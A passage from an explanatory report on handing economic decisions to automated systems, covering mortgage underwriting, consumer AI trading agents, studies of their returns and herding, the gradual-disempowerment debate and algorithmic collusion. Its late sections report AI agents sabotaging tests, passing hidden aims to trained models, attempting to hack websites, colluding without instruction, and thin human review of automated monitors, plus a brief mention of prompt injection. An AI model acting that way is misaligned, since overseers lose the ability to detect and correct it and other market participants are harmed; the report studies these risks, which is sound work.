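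Fannie Mae made both scores less important in November 2025, when it removed the minimum score of 620 for loans that go through its Desktop Underwriter software. The software already analyzed the borrower's credit report itself, and this analysis now determines whether a borrower with a low score is acceptable. Scores still affect what Fannie Mae charges for a loan, so lenders must keep buying them.

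Someone with a credit score of 610 and large savings may benefit. For the lender, an assessment inside the program run by Fannie Mae, the loan buyer, has replaced a threshold that everyone could see. The lender can set a stricter standard and turn down people the program would accept, but it cannot make the program accept anyone.

### Who was in control

The five questions have these answers in 2026 for a German bank that relies on SCHUFA scores and for an American lender that sells its mortgages to Fannie Mae.

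1. Who sets the goal? The German bank decides how much risk to take. Fannie Mae decides for the American lender, under its regulator's direction.
2. Who can change the rule? SCHUFA can change its formula, and Fannie Mae its software. The Federal Housing Finance Agency decides which firms' scores count. Neither lender can change a score, though each can raise its own minimum.
3. Who can override a single decision? The bank's staff can approve someone with a poor score, but rarely do. The American lender can refuse a loan that the software accepts, or review a "refer" by hand under Fannie Mae's rules. An applicant in the EU can demand an explanation and, in many cases, a human review.
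4. Who can leave, and at what cost? The bank can buy scores elsewhere or build its own model, if it has enough data. The American lender can keep its loans or sell to Freddie Mac, which has the same regulator. Applicants can try another lender, but it will probably consult the same files.
5. Who bears the loss? The German bank when its borrowers default, and Fannie Mae on the loans it has bought. Applicants bear the cost of a wrong refusal, as OQ and CK said they had.

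## Language-model agents with brokerage accounts, 2023 to 2026

Customers of an online broker can now write their own trading rules, whereas a bank that relies on SCHUFA scores has to accept a formula that somebody else wrote. In September 2026 Robinhood, an American broker with about 29 million customers, began offering them AI agents that trade on instructions in ordinary English. The customer has the formal right to decide everything the agent does, but trading records from the same year suggest that the firms that supply the model and design the software around it have much of the effective control.

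### Advice from a chatbot

Language models first reached most savers as advisers. By 2023 anyone could ask a chatbot how to invest, but people still had to place the orders themselves, so the chatbot's advice affected their investments only as far as they followed it.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios and could revise their own. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had each produced one of the portfolios in spring 2024 from the same table of products. GPT-4 Turbo's was risky and concentrated, while GPT-4o's was more cautious and varied. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI system, but not which one.

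About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations passed through to people's final choices. If one model put 60 per cent into risky products and the other 20 per cent, the two groups' final choices would differ by about 15 percentage points. Most participants (81 per cent) changed something, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

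People who saw the riskier portfolio took more risk and could expect a higher return, but there was no detectable difference between the groups in the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. Each person in the experiment saw randomly assigned advice. If a pension company chose the model, it would influence how much risk its members took, probably without their knowing. The models are old and the balance was imaginary, so the figure of 37 per cent may not apply to real pensions today.

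### From advice to orders

Companies then let the models trade. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes a public contest in 2025 in which the company nof1 gave six models $10,000 each. Brokers followed within months. The dates below come from Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), except the date of Robinhood's September release, which comes from Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026).

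| Date in 2026 | Firm | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Public, a broker | Agents inside its own app |
| 27 May | Robinhood | A way for customers to connect an outside agent |
| 11 June | Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | A way to connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude |
| Late June | SoFi, a financial services company | A program that runs strategies the customer has reviewed |
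| Late September | Robinhood | Agents inside its own app |

Coinbase's service lets an assistant trade and make payments within limits the customer sets. Unlike a robo-adviser, such an agent has to interpret what the customer writes, as The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) points out. An agent told to "reduce your exposure in case of a dramatic increase in volatility" has to decide what counts as dramatic, how much to sell and which shares to sell first. Hart's point that no contract covers every case applies with some force here, because the customer may write only one sentence and the model fills in the rest.

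### What Robinhood's customers agree to

Robinhood's service in May suited people who could connect a program of their own, but the September release required no technical skill. Roberts describes a demonstration in which the user named her agent, chose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and typed requests such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Robinhood also announced standing instructions called Loops, which could check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions were met, or look for opportunities overnight. In mid-November the comparison site Finder still listed Loops as coming soon.

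Robinhood gives the customer several ways to limit an agent.

- The agent trades only in a separate account, with money she has put there. An outside agent can also read the balances and history of her other Robinhood accounts.
- She can cap how much it trades at a time.
- She can require it to ask before each trade. This setting is on by default for Robinhood's own agents, but in November some customers with outside agents could not yet use it.
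- She receives a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

The separate account is probably the strongest of these protections because it works even if the saver pays no attention. If the saver from the first section gives an agent $2,000 of her $20,000, its mistakes should not affect the other $18,000. Approval, by contrast, depends on her judgement. If an agent proposes twenty trades a day in companies she has never studied, she will probably start approving them unread, as the overloaded principal does in Aghion and Tirole's model.

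The contract leaves responsibility with the customer. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, which covers outside agents, says that "all investment decisions are yours" and that the customer assumes all the risk. It makes the customer responsible for monitoring the agent, but warns that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Robinhood says it does not supervise or audit the agents, and according to Finder the same applies to agents inside its own app.

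Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it likens an agent's suggestions to those a customer might get from the internet or a friend. The comparison is weak for the built-in agents, because a friend does not usually place the order, and Robinhood chooses which models to offer, which data they can use and which settings are on by default. Robinhood's position depends on the customer's formal right to decide. In the SCHUFA case, the European court did not treat that kind of right as decisive and considered whose output settled the matter in practice.

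Few customers have tried the agents. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July, and Finder reported about 200,000 in November, or under 1 per cent of customers. Those accounts had traded $1.6 billion, an average of $8,000 each.

### Warnings and unanswered questions

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has warned its members about AI agents but has not written new rules for the agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's Greg Ruppert writes that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give, or reason in so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. General-purpose agents may also lack the specialised knowledge a task needs. FINRA's existing rules still apply when a broker uses AI, but it is less clear what a broker owes a customer who uses an agent to trade.

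On 23 June 2026 seven Democratic members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC to ask whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's legal duties, and when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and about the risk that agents trained on similar data will all trade the same way. They wanted answers to their 13 questions by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) had found no public reply by 13 August.

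### Do the agents beat the market?

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said the company was giving customers "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". Many published tests of trading agents report returns above the market's, but those results are easy to inflate.

A common error in testing trading agents is to match headlines to prices by date alone. If a company publishes its results at 4.05 in the afternoon, five minutes after the market closes, the agent can then trade on them at the four o'clock price. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad. The rule earned 0.32 per cent a trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07 per cent when it could trade only after publication, at the next opening price.

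Wang built a test that avoids this error and ran it on six models. Every fifth trading day, each model received prices, indicators and headlines for 56 large American companies and could buy shares in up to ten of them. The models traded through three periods. Some runs hid the company names and the dates, and the table gives results for those runs.

| Total return | January to November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
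|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Worst and best model, on average | −0.6% to +8.1% | −8.4% to +1.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

All six models lost less than the market in 2022, but they also held a lot of cash. A portfolio with half its money in safe government bills would have lost only about 9 per cent that year, without any skill. Wang therefore separated each return into the part explained by exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares or recent winners, and the remainder, called alpha. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78 per cent of the return.

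None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because one year of trading is so noisy that a run needed an alpha of about 14 per cent to reach significance. The average alpha across all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3 per cent a year, with a margin of error that barely reached above zero. Wang also compared each purchase and sale with the same trade in a random company from the same sector. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected by chance.

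The agents' timing in the 2020 crash was poor. They held 69 per cent of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14 per cent at its low in March and only 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Portfolio insurance also sold as prices fell in 1987, but its formula required it to.

The five models that made regular trades favored companies with good news, but this did not improve their returns. When Wang removed the headlines from two models' instructions, or gave them headlines about the wrong companies, their returns did not measurably change. By the time the models could trade, prices already mostly reflected the news.

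Wang tested small to mid-size models. The test did not cover the strongest models available in 2026, or GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8, which Robinhood's customers can choose. Barton and colleagues provide some evidence on stronger models. In June 2026 they gave three leading models, including Claude Fable 5, the same 416 trading situations from an earlier week and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest of the three. A seven-day replay cannot rule out an advantage that takes months to appear, and agents with private data or faster news might do better. But there is so far little reason to expect an agent that reads public news once a week and buys shares in large American companies to earn more than an index fund.

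Wang's agents were much better at following rules than at choosing stocks. In a separate test, Wang added a sentence telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30 per cent in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The proportion of its money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points, and the largest drop from a peak shrank by 9 points. No rule improved its choice of companies. Wang concludes that whoever builds an agent should supply any winning idea and let the model carry it out.

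### A winning account that ran without a language model

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which two language-model analysts, one for company news and one for the economy, advise a program that buys about ten stocks with strong recent returns. From March to August 2026, its simulated account gained 34.5 per cent, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4 per cent.

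The analysts played no part in this result, because throughout the period the account used the fixed rules that the system falls back on when no model's report is available. The account also took much more risk than the index fund. Its largest fall from a peak was 26.8 per cent, against 6.3 per cent for the fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower.

Jia and colleagues later reran the period in simulation with the language models switched on. All three versions they tried, including one without any models, returned between 55.5 and 58.7 per cent. These simulations are less reliable than the account's actual results, partly because some trades used prices from before the information was available, but the similar returns suggest that the models added little. Letting a model decide how much cash to hold gave about the same return as always holding 5 per cent. A customer who saw only the total return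 could not have known that nearly all of it came from the rule for buying recent winners.

### Thousands of agents and one token

The largest record of agents trading their owners' money comes from DX Research Group, which ran two trading systems in 2026. Barton and colleagues, who wrote the study, were on the company's staff. The company has an interest in the results, but they are mostly unflattering to its products.

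In DX Terminal Pro, which ran for 21 days from late February, users put ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts called vaults. A copy of the same language model managed each vault and could buy, sell or wait about every five minutes. The market consisted of twelve memecoins, tokens that have little value apart from the attention they attract.

Only 16.2 per cent of the vaults ended with a profit, and the median vault kept 49 per cent of its value. Fees alone could have caused losses that large. Each trade cost 2.3 per cent, so an agent that made ten purchases and ten sales at unchanged prices would have lost 37 per cent. Owners together still withdrew 92 per cent of the ether they had deposited, which suggests that larger vaults, or money the agents left alone, did better than the median. The company had designed the contest to be harsh and had no human traders for comparison, so the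 16.2 per cent figure is weak evidence of whether people would have done better.

The trading pattern is more worrying than the losses. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The vaults' portfolios also became more similar over the three weeks. The quant funds of August 2007 had at least designed their strategies separately, whereas these agents shared a model, a market and most of their instructions. Although some agents were usually selling while others bought, the hour of FEET purchases is an example of the herding that Foster and Sherman asked the SEC about.

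DX Research Group's later system, DXAP, let users create agents that trade perpetuals, contracts that follow the price of an asset and allow the trader to borrow heavily. Most of the agents' accounts used imaginary money at real prices. In the week to mid-August, 15 per cent of the agents made money, compared with 53 per cent of a sample of ordinary traders from the same exchange's leaderboard. Using the leaderboard may overstate how well ordinary traders did.

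### Who decides what an agent buys

An owner in either system wrote a strategy in her own words and set five sliders for preferences such as how often to trade and how much risk to take. Barton and colleagues found that the sliders, and software the owner never saw, affected the agents' behaviour more than her strategy did.

The clearest case is a list that DXAP showed each agent on screen, containing the three assets that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three that people were trading most. Almost half of all purchases (46.5 per cent) were of assets on this list, compared with about 9 per cent if agents had chosen at random. Barton and colleagues then compared the third-biggest riser, which was on the list, with the fourth, which was not. The two were about equally attractive, but agents chose the third 1.75 times as often. This comparison, which resembles the one between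 borrowers just above and below a credit score of 620, is good evidence that appearing on the list caused the purchases. The company could have changed them by showing four names instead of three.

The risk slider largely determined how much agents borrowed. The median position was five times the money behind it, so a 4 per cent fall in price would cost a fifth of the stake. Agents borrowed just as much to trade the most volatile assets as the least volatile, although prices of the most volatile varied almost six times as much. The exchange forcibly closes a position when its losses have used up the stake. Agents that followed recent price moves and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum accounted for 11 per cent of all positions and 62 per cent of these forced closures.

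Telling the agent to be careful did not solve this. Some agents calculated, before trading, how far the price could fall before a forced closure. They borrowed as much as the others and had more forced closures, probably because they were already planning aggressive trades. A mechanical rule did better in a recalculation of 6,400 positions, where selling automatically after a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain would have improved the result by 0.39 per cent per position. But such a rule depends on the software that applies it, and during one two-day period a technical limit left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic protection they were supposed to have.

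Owners could not always tell which of their instructions an agent would follow. In DX Terminal Pro, the sliders limited what an owner's written strategy could do, but in DXAP, a written strategy that called for frequent trading often overrode the slider meant to restrain it. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later.

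This seems to contradict Wang's finding that agents follow rules reliably, but Wang's agents received one set of instructions each time and had no long-term memory. The DX agents had to reconcile sliders, written strategies and stored notes that could conflict. A consumer product is likely to be more like the DX systems, because customers change their minds and want an agent that remembers them.

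If an owner writes "buy what is doing well", DX Research Group chooses the model, decides which three rising assets it sees, translates the risk slider into an amount to borrow and writes the software that sends the order. The owner has stated the goal, but others make most of the decisions that determine her profit or loss. Owners who wrote concrete, numerical instructions were profitable much more often than the typical owner, which suggests that precision gives back some control, though they may also have been better investors to begin with.

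Nobody has published a similar study of Robinhood's agents, so it is unknown whether they respond to lists and defaults the same way. If they do, Robinhood could steer what its customers buy by changing which data its agents see first. It offers some outside data services free for a limited period. A broker that earns more when customers trade more would have a reason to favour data that prompts trading, and customers would find this harder to detect than Schwab's cash holdings, which appeared on their statements.

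### How far banks let AI decide

Banks have been more cautious about automating their own decisions than brokers have been about automating their customers'. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that 75 per cent of financial firms used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous (cited in Sisodia, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*). These figures include older uses of AI such as fraud detection as well as language models, and predate the trading agents of 2026, so the autonomous share may have grown since.

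The best-known bank systems find and rewrite information. In 2023 Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant that uses the bank's own research to answer questions and links to the source. Another of its programs takes notes on client meetings and drafts an e-mail, which the adviser can edit. JPMorgan Chase released an internal AI system in 2024 and had 200,000 employees on it within eight months. The banks supplied these accounts, which describe what staff can use but not how much it helps.

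Sisodia proposes that how much banks delegate should depend on how serious and reversible a mistake would be and how well someone can check the result independently. A program can act alone, within limits, if mistakes are small, easy to undo and easy to detect. If a decision is serious and hard to check, the program should only gather information. A loan approval falls between these cases. Software can verify much of the application, but a bad loan is hard to take back, so the model may make a recommendation and a person should sign. By these criteria, it is fairly safe to let an agent trade a few hundred dollars under a strict cap, but not to let it invest most of someone's savings on a vague instruction, because the losses may be permanent and the saver has little to check the agent's choices against.

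Incentives probably explain part of the contrast. A bank that lets a program approve bad loans loses its own money and has to answer to its regulator, while under Robinhood's terms the customer bears an agent's losses.

Requiring a person to sign off protects the bank only if that person can still judge the work. Junior staff have usually learned finance by doing the searching, drafting and basic analysis that AI now does for them. Sisodia warns that their output may improve faster than their ability. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E would then fall over the course of a career. A bank could keep a person in charge of every decision while fewer of those people knew enough to reject one.

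### Who was in control

For a Robinhood customer with one of its built-in agents in late 2026, the five questions have these answers.

1. Who sets the goal? The customer, in her own words. The model decides what she meant wherever she was vague.
2. Who can change the rule? She can rewrite her instructions and limits at any time. Robinhood can change the defaults, the data and the choice of models, and OpenAI or Anthropic can change the models themselves.
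3. Who can override a single decision? She can reject a trade if she has left approvals on and reads them. Without approvals, she learns of a trade from a notification after the agent has placed it.
4. Who can leave, and at what cost? She can disconnect the agent with one tap, but she keeps whatever it has bought until she sells it.
5. Who bears the loss? She does, under Robinhood's terms. Foster and Sherman have asked the SEC how far the broker and the AI developer are also responsible.

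## The argument over handing economic decisions to more capable AI, 2025 to 2026

The trading agents that brokers offered in 2026 gave customers little reason to expect better returns than an index fund's. If more capable AI makes better economic decisions than people, savers and companies may delegate much more than trading, including decisions about what to build, whom to hire and which businesses to fund. Some researchers expect people as a whole to lose influence over the economy as a result, while others expect the AI's owners to gain it. Some also think that refusing to delegate could be a bigger mistake than delegating.

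### AI catches up with professional forecasters

Lending and investing depend on predicting events, so forecasting contests give an early sign of whether AI can do what its sellers promise. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The table shows the bots' scores relative to the professionals' (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A score of zero would mean a tie.

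| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the last one about 93 per cent of the time. Human professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone separately. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the typical bot is probably much weaker than the best ten.

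In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a different test. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of prediction. Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It had not found AI models to be as good as superforecasters in its own work, though it admitted that the sample was small. It also objected that a model anchored to market prices changes its forecast whenever the market moves, even if the news means little. This matters to investors because a forecast that copies the market price cannot help them beat the market.

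Some companies already claim to beat the market. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another who said his company was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Alexander believed them, but founders whose programs lost money have little reason to mention it. The contests are better evidence, and they suggest some performance promises will soon be true. People would then have less reason to check what their delegates do.

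### How sensible handovers could add up to a loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of the economy without any AI system trying to take it.

1. The economy serves people fairly well because it depends on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour.
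2. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to more complex ones. AI may eventually do almost any mental work better, which would leave displaced workers with nowhere to move.
3. Companies that let AI choose their investments and suppliers decide faster and better than companies that insist on human oversight. AI is also easy to copy, and employers face fewer rules and taxes on it than on staff.
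4. Companies and workers see this coming and spend less on training people, which makes the switch more likely.
5. As wages shrink, so does the share of production that people's spending directs. Strikes and boycotts also lose their force.
6. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence governments and culture, which might otherwise have protected people's position.

People could grow richer while directing a smaller share of spending. If consumers now direct $70 of every $100 spent, and the economy grows tenfold while their spending only doubles, they will direct $140 of every $1,000. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities.

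80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders, so its rivals adopt AI too. Years later a board overrules its AI's advice and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. The directors still have formal control, but using it has become too expensive.

Delegating economic decisions to AI does not necessarily disempower people. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), whether deferring to AI is harmful depends on its effects, such as whether it distorts a person's view of reality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, requiring that people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that test, a saver who can still sell her index fund is not permanently disempowered, even if she makes few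 investment decisions herself.

The earlier cases only partly support the third step of the argument. Competition pushed lenders to automate in the late 1990s, when they could not have handled a rush of refinancing by hand. But savers who moved to index funds faced no rivals, and most workers in default retirement funds never made a decision. The fifth step has no precedent, because the lenders and investors in these cases still lived in an economy that needed human workers.

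### Davidson's reply and the owners of AI

The AI researcher Tom Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he described as very rough notes. He thinks handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what people want it to. In his view, people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so keeping the decisions for themselves might be "a grave mistake".

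He also doubts the economic argument. If nobody earns wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn their own money, governments could tax it heavily. And because the process would be slow, people could study problems as they appeared and use AI to help solve them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

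Davidson then tried to build the strongest case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 companies compete to sell AI, and customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who insist on truthful AI keep some control through their investments, but they are a shrinking minority.

Davidson expects wealth and power would end up with relatively few people. Carvalho (2025) makes this his central concern in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, and asks who will control the people who control the AI. A few companies could supply much of the world's mental labour and then harm a business or even a country by cutting off its access. Elites that no longer needed workers or soldiers would also have less reason to pay for schools or share their income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme. *Prioritization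 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who imagined people handing most decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies.

The history of automated finance fits this view better than the idea that everyone loses control. When loan officers, lenders or savers lost control, other people gained it, such as head-office executives, Freddie Mac's managers or the committee that runs the S&P 500. But this history also counts against Davidson's assumption that people who own capital will keep their influence. Savers own index funds and receive the gains, while fund managers cast the votes. Millions of people could likewise live on income from AI companies and have no say in what those companies do.

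His hope that people will fix problems as they appear has some support. Exchanges adopted trading halts within a year or so of the 1987 crash, and price bands three years after the flash crash. But both followed sudden and very public accidents. The Big Three gained their voting power over two decades without such an accident, and it took until December 2026 for the SEC to tell index funds that they don't have to vote. A gradual loss of influence might look more like the Big Three's case than like the crashes.

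### Whether AI favours decisions at the centre

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal and which lorry is half empty today, but can't put all of this in a report. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether AI removes this obstacle.

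They adapt Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership to a chain of branches, such as cafés. The local managers and head office each put in effort that no contract can specify, and each tries harder if they own the assets that make the effort pay. Two numbers determine who should own the branches. Coordination by head office multiplies the value of effort by λ. If a manager ran his branch without head office, he would still get a share of that value, a. With two branches, central ownership is certain to be better if

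λ > 1 + 3a.

If a is 0.1, coordination has to make effort at least 30 per cent more valuable. This assumes that head office can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it cannot, a café is useless to head office without its manager, and local ownership is better however large λ is. Hayek made this point, and AI weakens it by turning more of what managers know into data that head office can copy.

Head office also has to make use of the data. If it can keep track of K branches out of N, the condition becomes

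λ > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 branches and *a* still at 0.1, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by 4.4 to justify central control if head office can follow 25 branches, but by only 1.1 if it can follow them all. So AI that reads more and reasons faster strengthens the case for central control even if it learns nothing new.

Retailers used computers to centralise decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, head office at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Scorecards shifted control to head office in a similar way. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, but other things also changed in those decades, so this is weak evidence about the effect of computers.

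Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will stay local. AI does worse on rare cases with little data, some decisions can't wait for a distant computer, and the law may require a person to decide. Suppliers' staff in the 2018 slider experiment, for example, seemed to have information about obscure customers that the model lacked. AI can also spread knowledge to small businesses, as ready-made scorecards did in the 1980s, but those businesses then depend on whoever holds the formula.

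### Comparing an AI delegate with a scorecard

A credit score estimates one thing about one person, so a wrong formula does less damage and the lender can check the score against what happened to the loan. An AI agent might have a mandate as broad as "run the company's finances". The closest precedent among the earlier cases is the manager of a fund whose only aim is growth, but he needs his directors' confidence and competes with other managers. Early evidence from the trading agents of 2026 suggests that vague instructions leave most choices to whoever supplied the model and the software, but nobody has tested this for a mandate to run a business.

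Readable rules have helped outsiders more than they have helped principals. Anyone can look up how the S&P 500 weights its companies, but a saver in an index fund cannot change the holdings. Readable scorecards let lenders defend themselves in court and let Congress ban particular questions. Regulators had more trouble with machine-learned models, and European judges eventually asked for explanations instead of formulas. An AI agent can explain itself in ordinary words, which no scorecard could do, but the older cases don't show whether its explanation would describe what really determined the decision.

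How soon people who delegate decisions can check the results has mattered more. An index fund's owner can compare her return with the market's every year, and index funds have mostly done what their sellers promised. Subprime loans took a year or two to go bad, by which time the lenders had sold them and made many more. If an AI chose which factories or research projects to fund, the results might take a decade to appear. Its record on short-term forecasts would be poor evidence of its judgement on long-term ones.

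A person's right to override a fast system is of little use unless something automatic stops the system first. Pension funds in 1987 had hours to reconsider their sales, and several used that time well. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, which was not enough. In the flash crash, a five-second pause triggered by a computer did more than any human decision.

The loss of human skill is harder to study from history. A lender that had scored applicants for twenty years may have had nobody left who could judge them without a score, but the studies of scoring measured defaults, not loan officers' abilities. Carvalho points out that people usually compare AI with a fixed human standard. If students and junior staff stop learning skills that AI already has, that standard will fall, and AI can overtake people without improving.

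### Trading programs that learn to collude

In August 2007, several hedge funds lost money at the same time because they had unknowingly bought similar shares. AI agents that share a model are even more likely to act alike, and may all make the same mistake. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a market can work well even with foolish traders, as long as their mistakes are independent and largely cancel out.

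Similar programs can also help each other at everyone else's expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few speculators know what an asset is really worth. If it is underpriced, each wants to buy a lot, but heavy buying pushes the price up and reduces profits for all of them. Together they would earn the most if each bought modestly. A program traded for each speculator and learned by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they learned to limit their trades and made more than they would have by competing.

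The programs did this in one of two ways, depending on the market. In markets with little random trading, the price revealed whether someone had traded heavily. The programs learned to trade modestly after a small price move and heavily after a large one, so a program that took extra profit in one round faced fierce competition in the next.

Where random trading was heavy, the cooperation came from a flaw in how the programs learned. Each program keeps an estimate of what an action earns, and adjusts it after using that action. Leaving out the part of the formula that deals with future rounds,

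new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest result,

where w is the weight on the latest result. Suppose that w is 0.1, heavy trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8. A lucky result of 40 raises the estimate for heavy trading from 10 to 13. The program keeps trading heavily, and ordinary results soon bring the estimate back down. An unlucky result of −20 lowers the estimate to 7. The program then switches to cautious trading, and because it rarely trades heavily again, it rarely gets a chance to correct the mistake. When all the programs make this mistake, they all profit from it.

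Either way, other investors paid more to trade and prices became less accurate. Dou and colleagues note that American competition law relies on evidence of communication or shared intent, and these programs had neither. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the researchers rule out. His objection to the word is reasonable, but the other investors lose just as much without an agreement.

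The evidence on collusion so far comes from simulations with fairly simple programs. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a more advanced method on two competing sellers. The programs could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36 per cent of the simulations they had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. A trading program that acts once a second would complete 50,000 rounds in about 14 hours, while a shop that changes its prices daily would need 137 years, unless it trained the program in a simulation first. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites an experiment in which language-model sellers colluded more when they could communicate with each other, and some models colluded more readily than others.

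A fund that tells its program to maximise profit may get collusion it never asked for and cannot see. It also has little reason to look for it, since it shares in the profit.

### A delegate with aims of its own

Older systems such as credit scorecards had no goals of their own. When one worked against its users, investigators could trace the cause to an error or to a company's interests, as the SEC did with the cash holdings in Schwab's automated portfolios. An AI agent might pursue a goal that neither its user nor its developer intended. Human delegates also have their own aims, but employers can dismiss them, courts can punish them, and they work at a pace other people can follow.

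AI companies are now the clearest example of this kind of delegation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how these companies are handing AI development to AI agents. At Anthropic, agents wrote more than 90 per cent of new code by November 2026. The share of research and development led by agents rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

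Agents have taken over much of the checking too. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two records in a thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all records. People still set the general direction and approve the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

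Competition makes it hard to delegate the work but keep human approval. If a project takes nine days of work and one day of human approval, agents that work nine times as fast cut the work to one day, and approval then takes up half the total time. Anthropic has reported that its AI model Claude spends about 80 per cent of its sessions waiting for a person. Each remaining human step becomes a greater competitive disadvantage as the other steps speed up, much as Kulveit and colleagues predicted.

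Pistillo and colleagues fear that a misaligned agent could pass its aims on to the models it helps to train, or sabotage tests meant to reveal those aims. They cite cases in which misaligned agents tried to hack government websites and other companies, and a study in which standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned. This evidence does not establish that an agent will ever take over a company's research, but it weakens Davidson's argument in practice, because he recommends handing control to aligned AI, and developers cannot yet reliably tell whether an AI is aligned.

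### Who may let an agent in

A saver can use an outside agent only if her broker gives it access to her account. Zhang and Xu compare three rules for deciding whether it gets access.

- **Platform control.** The company that runs the accounts may shut out any agent. It can protect its systems, but users and the makers of agents will invest less in tools that it could later block.
- **User control.** The account holder may bring any agent she likes. She and its maker then invest more, but the maker does not bear the full cost of the fraud, leaks or overload that its agent causes, so it spends too little on safety.
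- **Certified delegation.** The platform must admit an agent that meets a published standard, and may refuse one that does not. The agent has to act with the user's permission, stay within limits, keep records and stop when she tells it to.

They simulated the three rules with numbers chosen for illustration. The table compares the results with an ideal in which everyone invests the right amount.

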